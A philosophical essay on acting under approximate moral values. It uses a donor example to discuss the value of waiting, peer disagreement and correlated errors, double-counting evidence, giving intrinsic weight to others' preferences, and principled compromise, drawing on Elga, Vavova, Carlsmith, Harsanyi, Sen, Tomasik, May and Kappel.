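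A less ambitious aim is to avoid irreversible decisions while there is still something to learn. The donor in the earlier example has a budget of 100, with credence 0.5 that schooling counts as much as health and 0.5 that it is worthless. If they must spend the money now, their best option is the 80–20 split, with an expected value of √80 + 0.5 × √20, or about 11.2. If waiting a year will tell them the answer, they will get 14.1 or 10 with equal probability, an average of about 12.1. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than about 14% of the budget. If there is only an even chance that they will learn the answer, this threshold falls to about 8%.

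Waiting has no such benefit if the donor's values don't determine an answer to this question, or if the donor is sure to ignore the answer. And by the time the donor learns that schooling matters, the children they might have helped may be too old for school.

Keeping options open is not neutral between moral views either. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that there is often "no safe option". For example, leaving distant stars unsettled could be a wise delay on one view, exactly right on an environmentalist view, and the loss of nearly everything of value on a view that favours as many happy lives as possible.

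An agent may also wrongly treat flexibility as valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a score is correct except that it gives a small value to something that is only a means. An agent that maximises the score then stays with the means and never pursues the end. The trustees of a charitable fund could make the same mistake. Suppose the fund takes 30 years to build up, and spending it does 100 units of good. The trustees also value a full fund at 5 units a year for the options it provides. If they spend the money whenever the fund is full, their average score is (100 + 5) / 30, or 3.5 a year. If they never spend it, they score 5 a year once the fund is full, but do no good.

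## Others' values as evidence about one's own

Waiting to spend the money only helps if the donor can learn something in the meantime. Other people are a cheap source of information, since many of them would score the same projects differently. The argument for treating their values as evidence has three steps:

1. The donor's values came from a fallible process, which included a particular upbringing and whatever arguments they happened to hear.
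2. Other people's values came from similar processes, and the donor has no general reason to think their own worked better.
3. When people disagree about the same question, at least one of them is wrong, and each answer carries some information about the right one.

The first step, doubting that our moral judgements are fully reliable, is the easiest to accept. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a long review of experiments and theories, finds several reasons for this doubt and finds it uncertain whether any attempt to rehabilitate these judgements succeeds.

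Suppose the donor thinks one person's freedom is worth 2 healthy years, so w = 2, and a friend thinks w = 6. If they are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best combined estimate is 4. The labour project is better whenever w is above 3, so the friend's opinion is enough to change the donor's choice.

Brian Tomasik applies the argument to idealised values in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). With different genes and circumstances, you would have held the values that others hold. You may yet come to share them, or you might have if you had heard arguments you will never hear. Tomasik concludes that other people's beliefs are some evidence of what an idealised version of you would believe. His essay argues for helping other value systems when doing so requires little sacrifice, and he thinks moral uncertainty gives that case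 only "some additional oomph".

These considerations aren't equally strong. A geologist might have grown up believing that the earth is a few thousand years old, but that is no reason to doubt its real age. Whether a future change of mind is evidence depends on what would cause it. Someone who plans to get drunk may expect to feel sure at midnight that they can drive, but they shouldn't treat that as evidence now. Tomasik includes social influence among the possible causes of a change in values, and it seems more like the effect of alcohol than like being persuaded by an argument. The arguments one hasn't yet heard are the strongest part of his case, because an idealised self would have heard them.

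### Giving a peer's view equal weight

Philosophers who study disagreement usually start with "epistemic peers". In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) counts someone as your peer about a claim if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. He argues that you should then give their conclusion the same weight as your own.

Elga's main example is a horse race. You and a friend, whom you consider just as good a judge, watch the finish. You are confident that horse A won, and your friend is confident that B did. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right. After 100 such disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and you would conclude that you were the better judge, even though nobody had told you who won any of the races. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that you should have been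 only 50% confident each time.

Some philosophers think people may give their own view extra weight because it is theirs. Others think that whoever has in fact judged the evidence correctly may keep their view. Elga's objection applies to both. Suppose you and a friend judge the same races. Even if you have judged them far better than your friend, comparing your answers gives you no evidence of that.

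Giving a friend's judgment equal weight sometimes lets you favour your own answer instead of splitting the difference. Suppose you work out that your share of a restaurant bill is $28 and your friend gets $280. Before doing the sum, you would have said that an answer that seems crazy to you is probably wrong, so you can favour your own. For the same reason, the donor can discount a friend who thinks one person's freedom is worth 10,000 healthy years, unless the friend finds w = 2 just as crazy and the donor has often lost such disputes.

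The view can also undermine itself, because someone who gives peers' opinions equal weight would have to move away from that practice after meeting a peer who rejects it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concludes that one can consistently compromise with peers on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement.

### Whether anyone can identify a moral peer

You can judge whether a friend is good at multiplication without relying on your answer to the problem in dispute, but it is harder to assess someone's moral judgement independently in this way. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also discussed related questions, such as whether people have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of them. So Ann doesn't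 regard Beth as a peer about abortion. If Ann sets aside her views on all these questions, she has too little of her moral outlook left to form any opinion of Beth's judgement. In either case, she doesn't have to give Beth's view equal weight.

Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, describes a scale that runs from someone who shares all your moral views except on abortion to a homicidal sociopath. The more you have in common with someone, the better you can judge their reliability, and the more their disagreement should trouble you.

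Sarah McGrath starts from the same difficulty and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Sherman (2014) in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, McGrath argues that because there is no uncontroversial way to check who is good at ethics, we have no more reason to suspect others of error than ourselves, and should treat everyone as a peer. Sherman finds the consequences alarming. He tentatively believes that human cloning isn't inherently wrong, but a large majority of Americans in a Gallup poll said that it was, so McGrath's view would require him to become highly confident that they were right. If people in the past count too, he might even have to be unsure whether slavery is wrong.

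The dispute is over what to do when you can't assess how likely the other person is to be right. Vavova contrasts two principles. One requires you to revise your view unless you have independent reason to think you are more likely to be right. The other requires it only if you have good independent reason to think the other person is at least as likely to be right. She imagines Zelda, who disagrees with you about everything and so leaves you with no independent reasons. The first principle would require you to give up all your beliefs, and the second none of them. Vavova prefers the second because the first turns the problem of disagreement into general scepticism.

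Her choice seems right for Zelda, but the donor needs something between these extremes. They may have a little evidence about a stranger's judgement, and they have to give the stranger's answer some weight, even if it is zero. When errors are independent, the best average weights each estimate by one over its error variance. If the stranger thinks w = 6 and their error variance is v times the donor's, the combined estimate is

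2 + 4 / (1 + v),

which is above 3 only if v is less than 3. The donor therefore doesn't need to decide whether the stranger is a peer. They only need to decide whether the stranger's error variance is more than three times their own, which is still a hard question but a more forgiving one.

Evidence of bias can give someone a neutral reason to discount another person's moral judgement. McGrath accepts that abolitionists had good reason to distrust the moral judgement of people who made money from slavery. Nobody can check directly that money distorts moral views, but people can check that it distorts judgement on other subjects. The donor can therefore discount the view of an employer of bonded labourers who says that freedom is overrated. The same test applies to the staff of the charity that would receive the grant.

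### Deferring without understanding

The donor could also ask an expert. According to *A plea for moral deference*, the most basic objection is that moral expertise doesn't exist, so there is nobody to defer to. The philosopher Cholbi argues more cautiously that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. If so, a utilitarian and a Kantian could reasonably consult different people.

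Many philosophers are uneasy about moral deference even when the adviser is reliable, and have called it "off-putting" and "fishy". Others, such as Paulina Sliwa and David Enoch, defend it. A common explanation of the unease, which Alison Hills has developed, is that someone who accepts a moral view on trust may know that an act is wrong without understanding why.

If a reliable adviser tells the donor that w is 4 and gives no reasons, the donor can choose the labour project but can't tell whether the figure also applies to prisoners. That is a drawback, but the labourers benefit just as much from a good decision the donor doesn't fully understand. The donor should therefore ask for reasons as well as an answer, and use the answer even if the reasons are unclear. Much of what the donor needs to know is factual. People who have lived in bonded labour know what it is like, and believing them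 about that isn't moral deference.

Matheson (2021) argues in *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* that when experts are divided over whether an act is seriously wrong, one should suspend judgement about who is right and avoid the act if one knows of a permissible alternative. For example, Vlad is about to crush a car in a junkyard when one friend screams that her daughter is inside and another says she isn't. He must wait, whether or not the girl is there. By the same reasoning, Alice must spend her £20 on bed nets as long as experts disagree about how much people are obliged to give.

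Matheson's rule could go wrong in a society whose experts are badly confused. If they were divided over interracial marriage, the rule would forbid it, because staying single is clearly permissible. He considers accepting this result, or limiting the rule to cases where caution has no significant moral downside. He adds that the rule doesn't apply to someone with a justified explanation of why the majority is mistaken, an exception that would often cover real cases of prejudice. The rule also doesn't help the donor choose between malaria and labour, because nobody thinks either project is seriously wrong.

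### What agreement is worth

One friend who disagrees may have made a mistake, but the donor might expect a hundred to be right. That depends on whether they would all make the same mistake. Let s² be the variance of each person's error, and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The average of n people's estimates then has error variance

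s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

This formula comes from adding the n variances, each s², to the n(n − 1) covariances, each r × s², and dividing the sum by n². *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (2026) gives the same formula for random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

The table gives the error variance of the average as a fraction of one person's.

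| Number of people | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.505 | 0.901 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Averaging people's moral judgments reduces only the errors they don't share. If two people's errors are independent, averaging their judgments halves the error variance. If the correlation between people's errors is 0.5, averaging even a hundred judgments leaves slightly more than half the variance.

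Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. With equal correlations that number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

which never exceeds 1/r. So when r is 0.1, a thousand people are worth about ten independent ones, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, suggests that ten similar experts may be worth only two or three independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 or 0.4.

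Shared upbringing raises r. If the donor's friends went to the same schools and read the same books, they probably learned to overlook the same things. Talking to one another raises r further. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that people's predictions become more alike when they can see what others have predicted, and that the crowd can become less accurate as a result.

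The donor can't detect a shared error from the friends' answers. If ten friends all put w between 1.5 and 2.5, their individual errors must be small, but all ten could still be too low by 3. The donor also can't measure r directly, because that would require knowing the true value of w. The donor can only guess r from how much the friends' backgrounds overlap, and even people from very different cultures may have biases common to all humans.

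A shared bias can be worse with yes-or-no questions. *Odds Law* includes a proof that majority voting still converges on the truth if shared influences never make people more likely to be wrong than right. If they sometimes do, some risk of error remains however many people vote. A society in which everyone grows up with slavery may be an example.

Elga's answer to a worry about self-trust also depends on r. He accepts that if 99 peers have independently assessed a question, one's own opinion should count for only a hundredth. But suppose the 99 all grew up together, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, while the donor's errors are independent of theirs. Their estimates together then provide only as much evidence as those of about two independent peers, and the donor's estimate should get about a third of the weight. If the donor thinks w is 2 and the others average 6, the combined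 estimate is about 4.7, compared with almost 6 if everyone's errors were independent.

Davis-Stober and colleagues find that the best judge to add to a crowd is the one who differs most from the others, ideally with errors that tend to go in the opposite direction. If the correlation between two people's errors is −0.5, averaging their judgements is as accurate as averaging those of four people whose errors are independent. This creates a problem for anyone who accepts Elga's and Vavova's account of peers, because the people whose moral judgement the donor can vouch for mostly think like the donor.

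A less reliable stranger can be more useful than a friend. Suppose a friend is as reliable as the donor, but their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging their estimates cuts the donor's error variance by 10%. Averaging with a stranger who has twice the donor's error variance, but independent errors, cuts it by 25%. The donor should therefore be willing to listen to people whose views seem somewhat odd, as long as there is some reason to think those views track what the donor is trying to estimate.

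Other people can also name goods that the donor has never considered. The number of people consulted hardly matters for this, because a hundred people with the donor's background may all leave out schooling, while one person who mentions it is enough to put it on the list. Once it is listed, giving it even a small weight can prevent a large loss.

### How the target changes the evidence

All this assumes that everyone is estimating the same number. If there is a moral truth about w, that assumption holds and the formula applies directly. The donor should look for reliable people whose backgrounds differ as much as possible from the donor's and from one another's.

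If the target is the donor's own idealised values, the friend's answer may be wrong for the donor because the friend misjudged what they themselves would value on reflection, or because the friend's idealised values differ from the donor's. If the first error has variance s² and the difference has variance D, the friend's answer has an error variance of s² + D as an estimate of the donor's values. The friend's answer of 6 changed the donor's choice when its error variance was less than three times the donor's. If the donor's own error variance is also s², the answer therefore changes the choice only if D is less than 2s².

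Predicting one's own tastes raises a similar problem. In *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, Müller-Trede and colleagues argue, with supporting evidence, that people can use others' opinions to predict what they themselves will enjoy, and that the benefit depends partly on how similar the others' preferences are to theirs. But people can check whether they enjoyed something, whereas they can't observe what their idealised self would value, so they can't find out which friends were the best guide to it.

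On this account, shared upbringing has two opposite effects. It raises r, which makes similar people less informative, but it probably also lowers D, since people who start from similar values are more likely to end up with similar ones. A donor who believes in a moral truth may therefore learn a great deal from someone from a distant culture, while a donor who wants to know where their own reflection would lead may learn little. Tomasik's argument is therefore weakest for the values most foreign to one's own, which are also the values people are most tempted to call worthless.

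If the donor only wants to describe their present values, a friend's opinion about freedom is nearly irrelevant, but the friend's opinion about the donor may be very useful, particularly if they have watched the donor make choices for years. If reflection leaves w anywhere between 2 and 5 and nothing about the donor settles it, w has no exact value for other people's answers to indicate. A friend might still raise a consideration that narrows the range, but counting how many people favor each answer can't narrow it.

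### Counting a disagreement once

Once the donor has moved from 2 to 4 because of the friend's opinion, hearing it again is no reason to move to 5. An agent who had already taken everything into account and had no doubts left would have nothing to learn from other people's values, and so would give them no weight as evidence. Any reason for that agent to care what others want would have to be of another kind.

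Taking account of a view means giving it some weight even when the reasons for it seem unconvincing. The donor may be wrong to reject the friend's argument, so their disagreement is still some evidence that the donor is mistaken.

However, a donor can easily count an argument twice. Suppose the donor's estimate is 2, a friend's is 6, and the two rest on independent evidence, so the right combined estimate is 4. The friend explains part of their evidence, and the donor moves from 2 to 3. If the donor then averages 3 with the friend's 6, they get 4.5, because the evidence the friend explained now counts in both estimates. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies the general problem of pooling expert opinions that rest partly on shared information. A donor who persuades a friend and then takes the friend's agreement as confirmation makes a similar mistake.

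People can also count a disagreement twice, once in their credences and again as a bonus for the other side. Suppose the donor judges that a stranger who thinks w = 6 has four times the donor's error variance. The combined estimate is then 2.8, which makes the labour project worth 48 and the malaria project 50. If the donor then adds 5 to the labour project out of respect for the stranger's view, it wins with 53. Adding 5 has the same effect as raising w to 3.3, which would be correct only if the stranger had about twice the donor's error variance, not four times.

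The same mistake is possible in a moral parliament. If the donor has already raised their credence in a theory because people they respect accept it, the theory has gained delegates. Giving those people extra delegates for the same reason would count their disagreement twice. The donor may have another reason to add 5 to the labour project, such as an agreement with the stranger, but it has to be one that would still apply if the donor knew w exactly.

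## Whether to give others' values intrinsic weight

Suppose the donor has learned everything that other people could teach them and now knows exactly what freedom is worth. Suppose also that the villagers who want their shrine repaired will never be able to return the favour. If the donor still counts the villagers' wish as a reason to repair it, the donor is giving that wish intrinsic weight.

A repaired shrine would probably make the villagers happier, and a donor who values happiness would count that anyway. To separate the wish from the happiness, suppose the shrine stands on a mountain nobody can climb any more, so the villagers will never find out whether anyone repaired it. Let k be the number of healthy years the donor would give up for the repair just because the villagers want it. If the donor cares only about health, freedom and happiness, k is zero. If k is above zero, the donor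 thinks this repair is worth something, though they would see no value in repairing a shrine nobody cared about.

This donor has kept their own values rather than adopting the villagers'. One of the donor's values is caring about what other people want, and they can be completely sure of it.

### Niceness towards agents with other values

Carlsmith argues in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) that decent people already give others' values intrinsic weight. He compares Clippy, which would kill everyone to turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips, with a total utilitarian who, given enough power, would at least in theory do the same to make whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. If people differed from Clippy only in what they wanted to fill the universe with, they would be just as dangerous to anyone who wanted something else.

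Carlsmith discusses a thought experiment that Yudkowsky put to the interviewer Lex Fridman, in which Fridman is trapped in a computer belonging to very slow-moving aliens whose society has something like factory farming. He is strong enough to escape and change their world. Yudkowsky accepts that Fridman, being "nice", wouldn't simply slaughter the aliens on his way out. In Carlsmith's view, niceness includes responding directly to what others want. The aliens don't want to die, which is in itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons could outweigh it. Niceness also involves helping others on their own terms when that requires little sacrifice, and not enslaving or oppressing them.

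Killing the aliens is a poor test of this idea because there are so many other reasons not to do it. For example, they may enjoy their lives. In a variation from Carlsmith that works better, the aliens are peaceful, feel no suffering and very little happiness, and spend all their resources on paperclips. Fridman could take over and convert their factories to produce something joyful. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that he should mostly leave them alone, even though he likes fun far more than paperclips.

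Concern for happiness can't explain this verdict, since it would favour the takeover. Perhaps the aliens' wish for paperclips has some moral weight, or perhaps it has none and Fridman should keep out because the factories belong to them.

### People who like paperclips

Carlsmith emphasises ownership. He imagines a liberal society like ours with one addition, a sect that appeared in the 1960s whose members want above all to make paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding. Boxes of paperclips fill their garages and back gardens, and the richer members own warehouses. Their neighbours may find this a waste of money, but liberals don't usually think that a wasteful hobby gives anyone a right to interfere, just as they tolerate neighbours who listen to noise music, collect stamps or practise Mormonism.

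Carlsmith calls a preference "meddling" if it concerns what other people do within a sphere that is properly theirs. Most theories of what makes the world good are meddling in this sense, because they rank whole worlds, including what people do within their own spheres. The donor's score is meddling too. It ranks a village that spends its savings on a clinic above one that spends them on a shrine, and the equation has no term for whose savings they are.

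He then imagines the sect growing. Its members are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and through honest trade they become more powerful than all other groups combined. They continue to respect other people's rights, and everyone else keeps a sphere that is very large by today's standards, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a different sort of catastrophe from the sect killing everybody and taking their property. It would be more like losing a race to settle empty land, and people may use violence to repel an invasion but not to win such a race.

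So toleration restrains people even when they are sure their own values are better. They can still argue, compete and refuse to help. The donor mustn't stop the villagers from spending their own money on the shrine, but that doesn't mean the donor has any reason to contribute.

Toleration has limits, and Carlsmith admits that they are hard to draw. Parents may not torture their children in the privacy of their homes, and a state's borders don't protect it when it commits genocide. In these cases, outsiders cross one boundary to prevent the violation of another. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that the idea of a boundary can determine these limits. Parents override their children's wishes when they choose their food, send them to school and have them vaccinated. People distinguish this from abuse by how much harm it does, and they disagree bitterly about what counts as harm. The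 same commenter worried that if boundaries carried great weight, people would learn to describe everything they wanted as a boundary that somebody else was violating.

Respect for boundaries may also not be enough for a good future. Carlsmith points out that love, joy and even consciousness could disappear from the world without anyone breaking a law or stealing anything. Someone who cares about these things must have enough power to preserve them.

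### When wishes and boundaries conflict

Giving weight to what people want and respecting their sphere of control often lead to the same choice, but they can conflict. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen uses the example of someone who wants their own walls pink when most of the community wants them white. Suppose the owner's wish has strength 10 and 200 neighbours each have an opposing wish of strength 0.1. The neighbours' wishes add up to 20, so anyone who weights wishes by their strength should favour white, but liberals think the owner should be allowed to have pink.

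The conflict can arise even when nobody is outvoted. Sen also imagined a prude, a lewd man and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
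|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | Prude reads it | Lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

If each man decides whether he reads the book, the prude doesn't read it and the lewd man does. But both would prefer that the prude read it instead. As the economics website Econlib explains, society's preferences then form a cycle: nobody reading is better than the prude reading, which is better than the lewd man reading, which is better than nobody reading.

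The circle disappears if one ignores each man's wishes about what the other reads. Ignoring them seems right here, but a general rule against counting wishes about other people's lives would exclude too much. The villagers may want a clinic for the next valley, and that wish doesn't seem to matter less than a wish for something of their own.

It seems better to treat a boundary as a limit on what the donor may do, and a wish as one consideration when the donor chooses within that limit. The neighbours' wish for white walls can then be a reason for the owner to choose white, without being a reason for anyone else to repaint the house.

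### Counting nothing but preferences

Preference utilitarianism takes intrinsic weight to its extreme, since it makes the satisfaction of preferences the only thing that matters. The economist John Harsanyi defended a version of it in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. He argues mainly from a principle he calls preference autonomy, that the ultimate test of what is good for someone is what that person wants. A donor who buys medicine for the villagers because it is good for them, when they would rather have the shrine, is judging their good by something other than what they want.

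Harsanyi counts only people's *true* preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. He distinguishes these from *manifest* preferences, which people show in their behaviour. If someone reaches for a glass of poison because they believe it is water, handing it to them satisfies their manifest preference but not their true one.

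Preference utilitarianism can appeal to people who don't believe in objective moral truths. They may not want to impose their own arbitrary values on the world, and an average of everyone's values looks less arbitrary. Carlsmith feels this appeal but thinks the view fails because of possible people, paperclippers and, above all, sadists.

If preferences matter, it is unclear whether those of possible people should count. If the preferences of all possible people count, including those who will never exist, the total includes every wish anyone could have along with its opposite, and it is hard to see how that total could guide a decision. If only the preferences of those who come to exist count, and satisfying more preferences is always better, then creating vast numbers of simple beings whose only desire is that seven remain prime would do enormous good. If only the preferences of people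 who already exist count, nobody has a reason to avoid creating a person whose life will be constantly frustrating, unless someone alive objects.

Trivial aims can outweigh serious ones if enough people hold them. Suppose a distant population of paperclip lovers would like the donor to make a heap of paperclips that none of them will ever see. If the donor values satisfying each of these wishes at a thousandth of a healthy year, satisfying 50,000 of them is worth as much as the malaria project, and with a larger population the donor would make the paperclips and leave the malaria patients untreated. It seems kind to make a few paperclips to please somebody, but not to let children die in order to satisfy a very large number of such wishes.

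Sadistic preferences are a worse problem, because they are bad and not merely pointless. If enough people wanted strongly enough for one stranger to suffer, a preference utilitarian would have to make the stranger suffer. Harsanyi avoids this by excluding preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that our obligations to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another out of spite. On his view, sadists remain members of the moral community, but their hostile preferences don't count.

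Excluding sadistic preferences is sensible, but preferences alone don't justify excluding them. A sadist who knows all the facts and reasons perfectly may still want a stranger to suffer, so this wish can be a true preference by Harsanyi's definition. To exclude it, Harsanyi has to judge what people want by some further standard, and he admits that he has no satisfactory general theory of which interests are legitimate. Anyone who makes such exclusions needs values besides the satisfaction of preferences, and can then decide how much weight to give the remaining preferences relative to those values.

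None of this shows that preferences should count for nothing. A donor can set k above zero for preferences about the shrine and at zero for preferences for cruelty, and still refuse to weigh a preference for paperclips against fighting malaria.

### Compromise without caring what others want

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, writes that compromise is important even for people who give others' values no intrinsic weight, including those who "don't care in the slightest" about other factions' goals or find them worrying. He has serious reservations about colonising space, but is willing to let others pursue it, and hopes that in return they will take precautions against future suffering. Through such a compromise, each side gets more of what it wants than it could expect from a fight.

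This is a strong argument for compromise because it can persuade people who feel no sympathy for each other, but it doesn't count against giving others' values intrinsic weight. Tomasik himself leans towards a form of preference utilitarianism in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, where he also considers which entities count as agents and whether to weight the sides of a moral disagreement by their power or their numbers.

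In a bargain, power decides that last question. Tomasik accepts that people with more power get more of what they want, and sees no way around this, though he adds that each person's own values can still count everyone equally. The villagers have no power over the donor, so a donor who only bargains has no reason to repair the shrine. Animals, people who will live long after us, and anyone too weak to resist are in the same position. It matters a great deal to all of them whether their values are given intrinsic weight.

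### Adele, Betty and reasons of principle

Political philosophers have a related dispute about whether anyone has a principled reason to compromise, apart from the practical benefits. Klemens Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, illustrates it with two people, Adele and Betty. Adele favours policy X because of her moral view P, and Betty favours policy Z because of a conflicting view, Q. Policy Y lies between the two. They have heard all of each other's arguments, and neither will change her mind. A fair procedure has chosen X, and Betty accepts the result. Adele could still offer Y, but she has nothing to gain by it.

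Simon May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, argues that someone in Adele's position has no reason to offer such a compromise. He distinguishes compromise from correction. People who correct their position have come to think it was mistaken, while people who compromise respond to disagreement by accepting something they still consider morally worse. May thinks only practical considerations, such as the need for votes or the danger of violent conflict, can justify compromise. He accepts that these can be very weighty, and he has no sympathy for fanatics.

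May examines several arguments for compromising on principle. One is that Adele should compromise because the question is difficult and she may be wrong. But whoever proposes Y may be wrong as well, and a policy isn't more likely to be right just because it lies in the middle. He calls such doubt "normatively inert", meaning that it gives Adele no reason to change her position until somebody shows her an actual mistake.

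Others appeal to respect and inclusion. May answers that Adele can respect Betty by taking her arguments seriously, replying to them properly and avoiding insults, and can include her by giving her a real part in the debate, all without giving up any of the policy. A final argument is that fair terms of cooperation should be acceptable to everyone they bind. May replies that fairness might require the terms to benefit everyone, which is different from requiring everyone to agree to them.

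The point about doubt seems too strong if it applies to someone who is still choosing a policy. When the donor's credences are spread over several values of w, the best project can be one they wouldn't choose if they were certain of the most likely value. May can accept this, because he assumes that Adele has already allowed for the risks in deciding that X is best. He then claims only that she shouldn't allow for them again, which is correct but leaves open how much Betty's disagreement should have mattered when Adele was deciding.

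Kappel's reply concerns that earlier stage. He agrees that if X is best once Adele has considered everything, she can't also have an overriding reason to choose Y, and that losing confidence isn't enough by itself. If her credence in P falls from 0.9 to 0.6, she still has more credence in P than in any rival, and Y may look no better to her. But Kappel proposes a Reduced Weight Principle, which says that the less credence people have in a moral consideration, the less weight they should give it. Considerations that both sides accept, including respect and inclusion, then count for relatively more.

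This can change the result. Suppose that if P is true, X is better than Y by 10 units. Adele and Betty also agree that including opponents' views in a policy is good, which makes Y better by 7 units.

| Adele's credence in P | Weight in favour of X | Weight in favour of Y | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 7 | X |
| 0.6 | 6 | 7 | Y |

Adele moves to the middle because of the disagreement, but only because she already thought inclusion was worth something. If the 7 were zero, X would win at any credence above zero. Losing confidence in P can let a small concern for Betty's views decide the matter, but it can't create that concern. (If Adele also comes to suspect that Q is true, this may help Y as well, but then she is using Betty's view as evidence.)

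The shared considerations may also have nothing to do with Betty. In another of Kappel's examples, one person values liberty and efficiency and the other values equality and efficiency. As they lose confidence in liberty and equality respectively, efficiency increasingly determines the policy. Kappel is still willing to call the result a compromise, and regards whether it counts as one as largely a matter of terminology.

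Other philosophers have answered May more directly. In *On the possibility of principled moral compromise* (2013), Daniel Weinstock argues that people who compromise show respect for those they have reason to consider their epistemic peers, and acknowledge their own limits as moral reasoners. The second reason would disappear if Adele had no such limits, and the first also seems to depend on what Betty might know. So neither reason would apply to the villagers once the donor had nothing left to learn from them.

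*What does morality require when we disagree?* argues instead that people have a reason of principle to accept democratic decisions they disagree with, which is possible only if disagreement can change what is right, all things considered. If it can, it can also give people a reason of principle to compromise. May already accepts that people can be committed on principle to majority rule, but he thinks this requires them only to give way when they lose, and Adele has won. Showing that she should make concessions anyway requires a further reason why Betty's views matter after a fair vote.

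If there is such a reason, it would be a reason for correction under May's definitions, because Adele would have discovered that X was worse than she thought because it ignored what Betty wanted. So May's argument doesn't rule out intrinsic weight, but it requires Adele to include it when she first compares the policies, just as the donor should include k in the score and not add something for the villagers afterwards.

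### Acting as if other values matter

Moral uncertainty might seem to be a simple reason to give others' values intrinsic weight. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that William MacAskill co-founded, advises readers to act as if other values have some intrinsic importance, even if they think wellbeing is most likely what matters. Its example is a diner who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. The diner has credence 0.55 that animal welfare doesn't matter morally and 0.45 that it does, in which case ordering the foie gras would be a serious wrong, so the risotto is clearly the better choice.

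The example is persuasive partly because the diner gives up nothing by choosing the risotto. A 1% chance of doing wrong by ordering something else would be enough reason to choose it if the only effect of that choice were to avoid the possible wrong.

80,000 Hours uses "other values" to mean things besides wellbeing that might be valuable, not whatever other people want. A donor who suspects that shrines are valuable in themselves has a reason to repair one in an abandoned village, even if nobody cares about it. Suspecting that people's wishes matter for their own sake would give the donor a reason to repair it only if somebody does care.

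Suppose the donor has credence 0.2 that the villagers' wish matters for its own sake, and thinks the repair is worth 10 healthy years if it does. The expected value of the repair is then 0.2 × 10 = 2 healthy years, so the donor should make the same choice about it as someone who is certain that k is 2.

The two would behave differently if the first donor resolved their doubt. That donor would value the wish at 10 healthy years if they concluded that such wishes matter, and at 0 if they concluded that such wishes don't. The person who was certain would still value it at 2. The first donor's 2 was an average of these two possibilities, not a belief that the wish was worth 2 healthy years.

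Hedging therefore gives others' values weight in practice, but only for someone who already has some credence that those values have intrinsic weight. Hedging isn't an argument for that claim, so the credence has to come from elsewhere, such as Carlsmith's case of the peaceful aliens.

Hedging doesn't automatically exclude sadists either. Suppose the donor has credence 0.1 that all wishes count, in which case satisfying a sadist's wish is worth 1 unit, leaving aside the harm to the victim. If every other view gives the wish a value of 0, its expected value is 0.1, so the donor gives it a little weight. But if the donor also has credence 0.3 that satisfying a cruel wish makes things worse by 1 unit, the expected value is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. Whether the sadist's wish counts for or against an act therefore depends on the donor's credences, whereas Harsanyi excludes it regardless of them.

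### What approximation adds

Approximate values don't directly strengthen Carlsmith's argument, because he thinks even someone who is sure that joy is better than paperclips should leave the peaceful aliens alone. Tomasik's argument also works without them, since two agents who are certain of their values can still gain from a deal. Hedging does depend on one's values being approximate, and so does Kappel's argument, which relies on a loss of confidence to make shared considerations decisive.

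People whose values are only approximate have another reason to respect boundaries. A donor who controls only their own money can do only limited damage with a bad score, while the villagers and other donors keep using different ones. If the donor controlled everybody's spending, a good missing from the score might disappear everywhere. But this is a reason to avoid letting one fallible agent make every decision, and it would apply even if nobody's wishes mattered for their own sake.

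Doubt can also be a reason to hold on to power. Yudkowsky proposed that a very advanced AI system should do what idealised humans would want, so far as their wishes agreed. He wanted this to cover all of humanity and not just the system's programmers, partly out of fairness. Carlsmith argues that the same reasons seem to support including AI systems with moral status, if people already share the world with them by then. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai objected that humans should keep their options open. They could share power later if reflection showed that they should, but if they gave resources away now and this proved a moral catastrophe, they might be unable to get them back.

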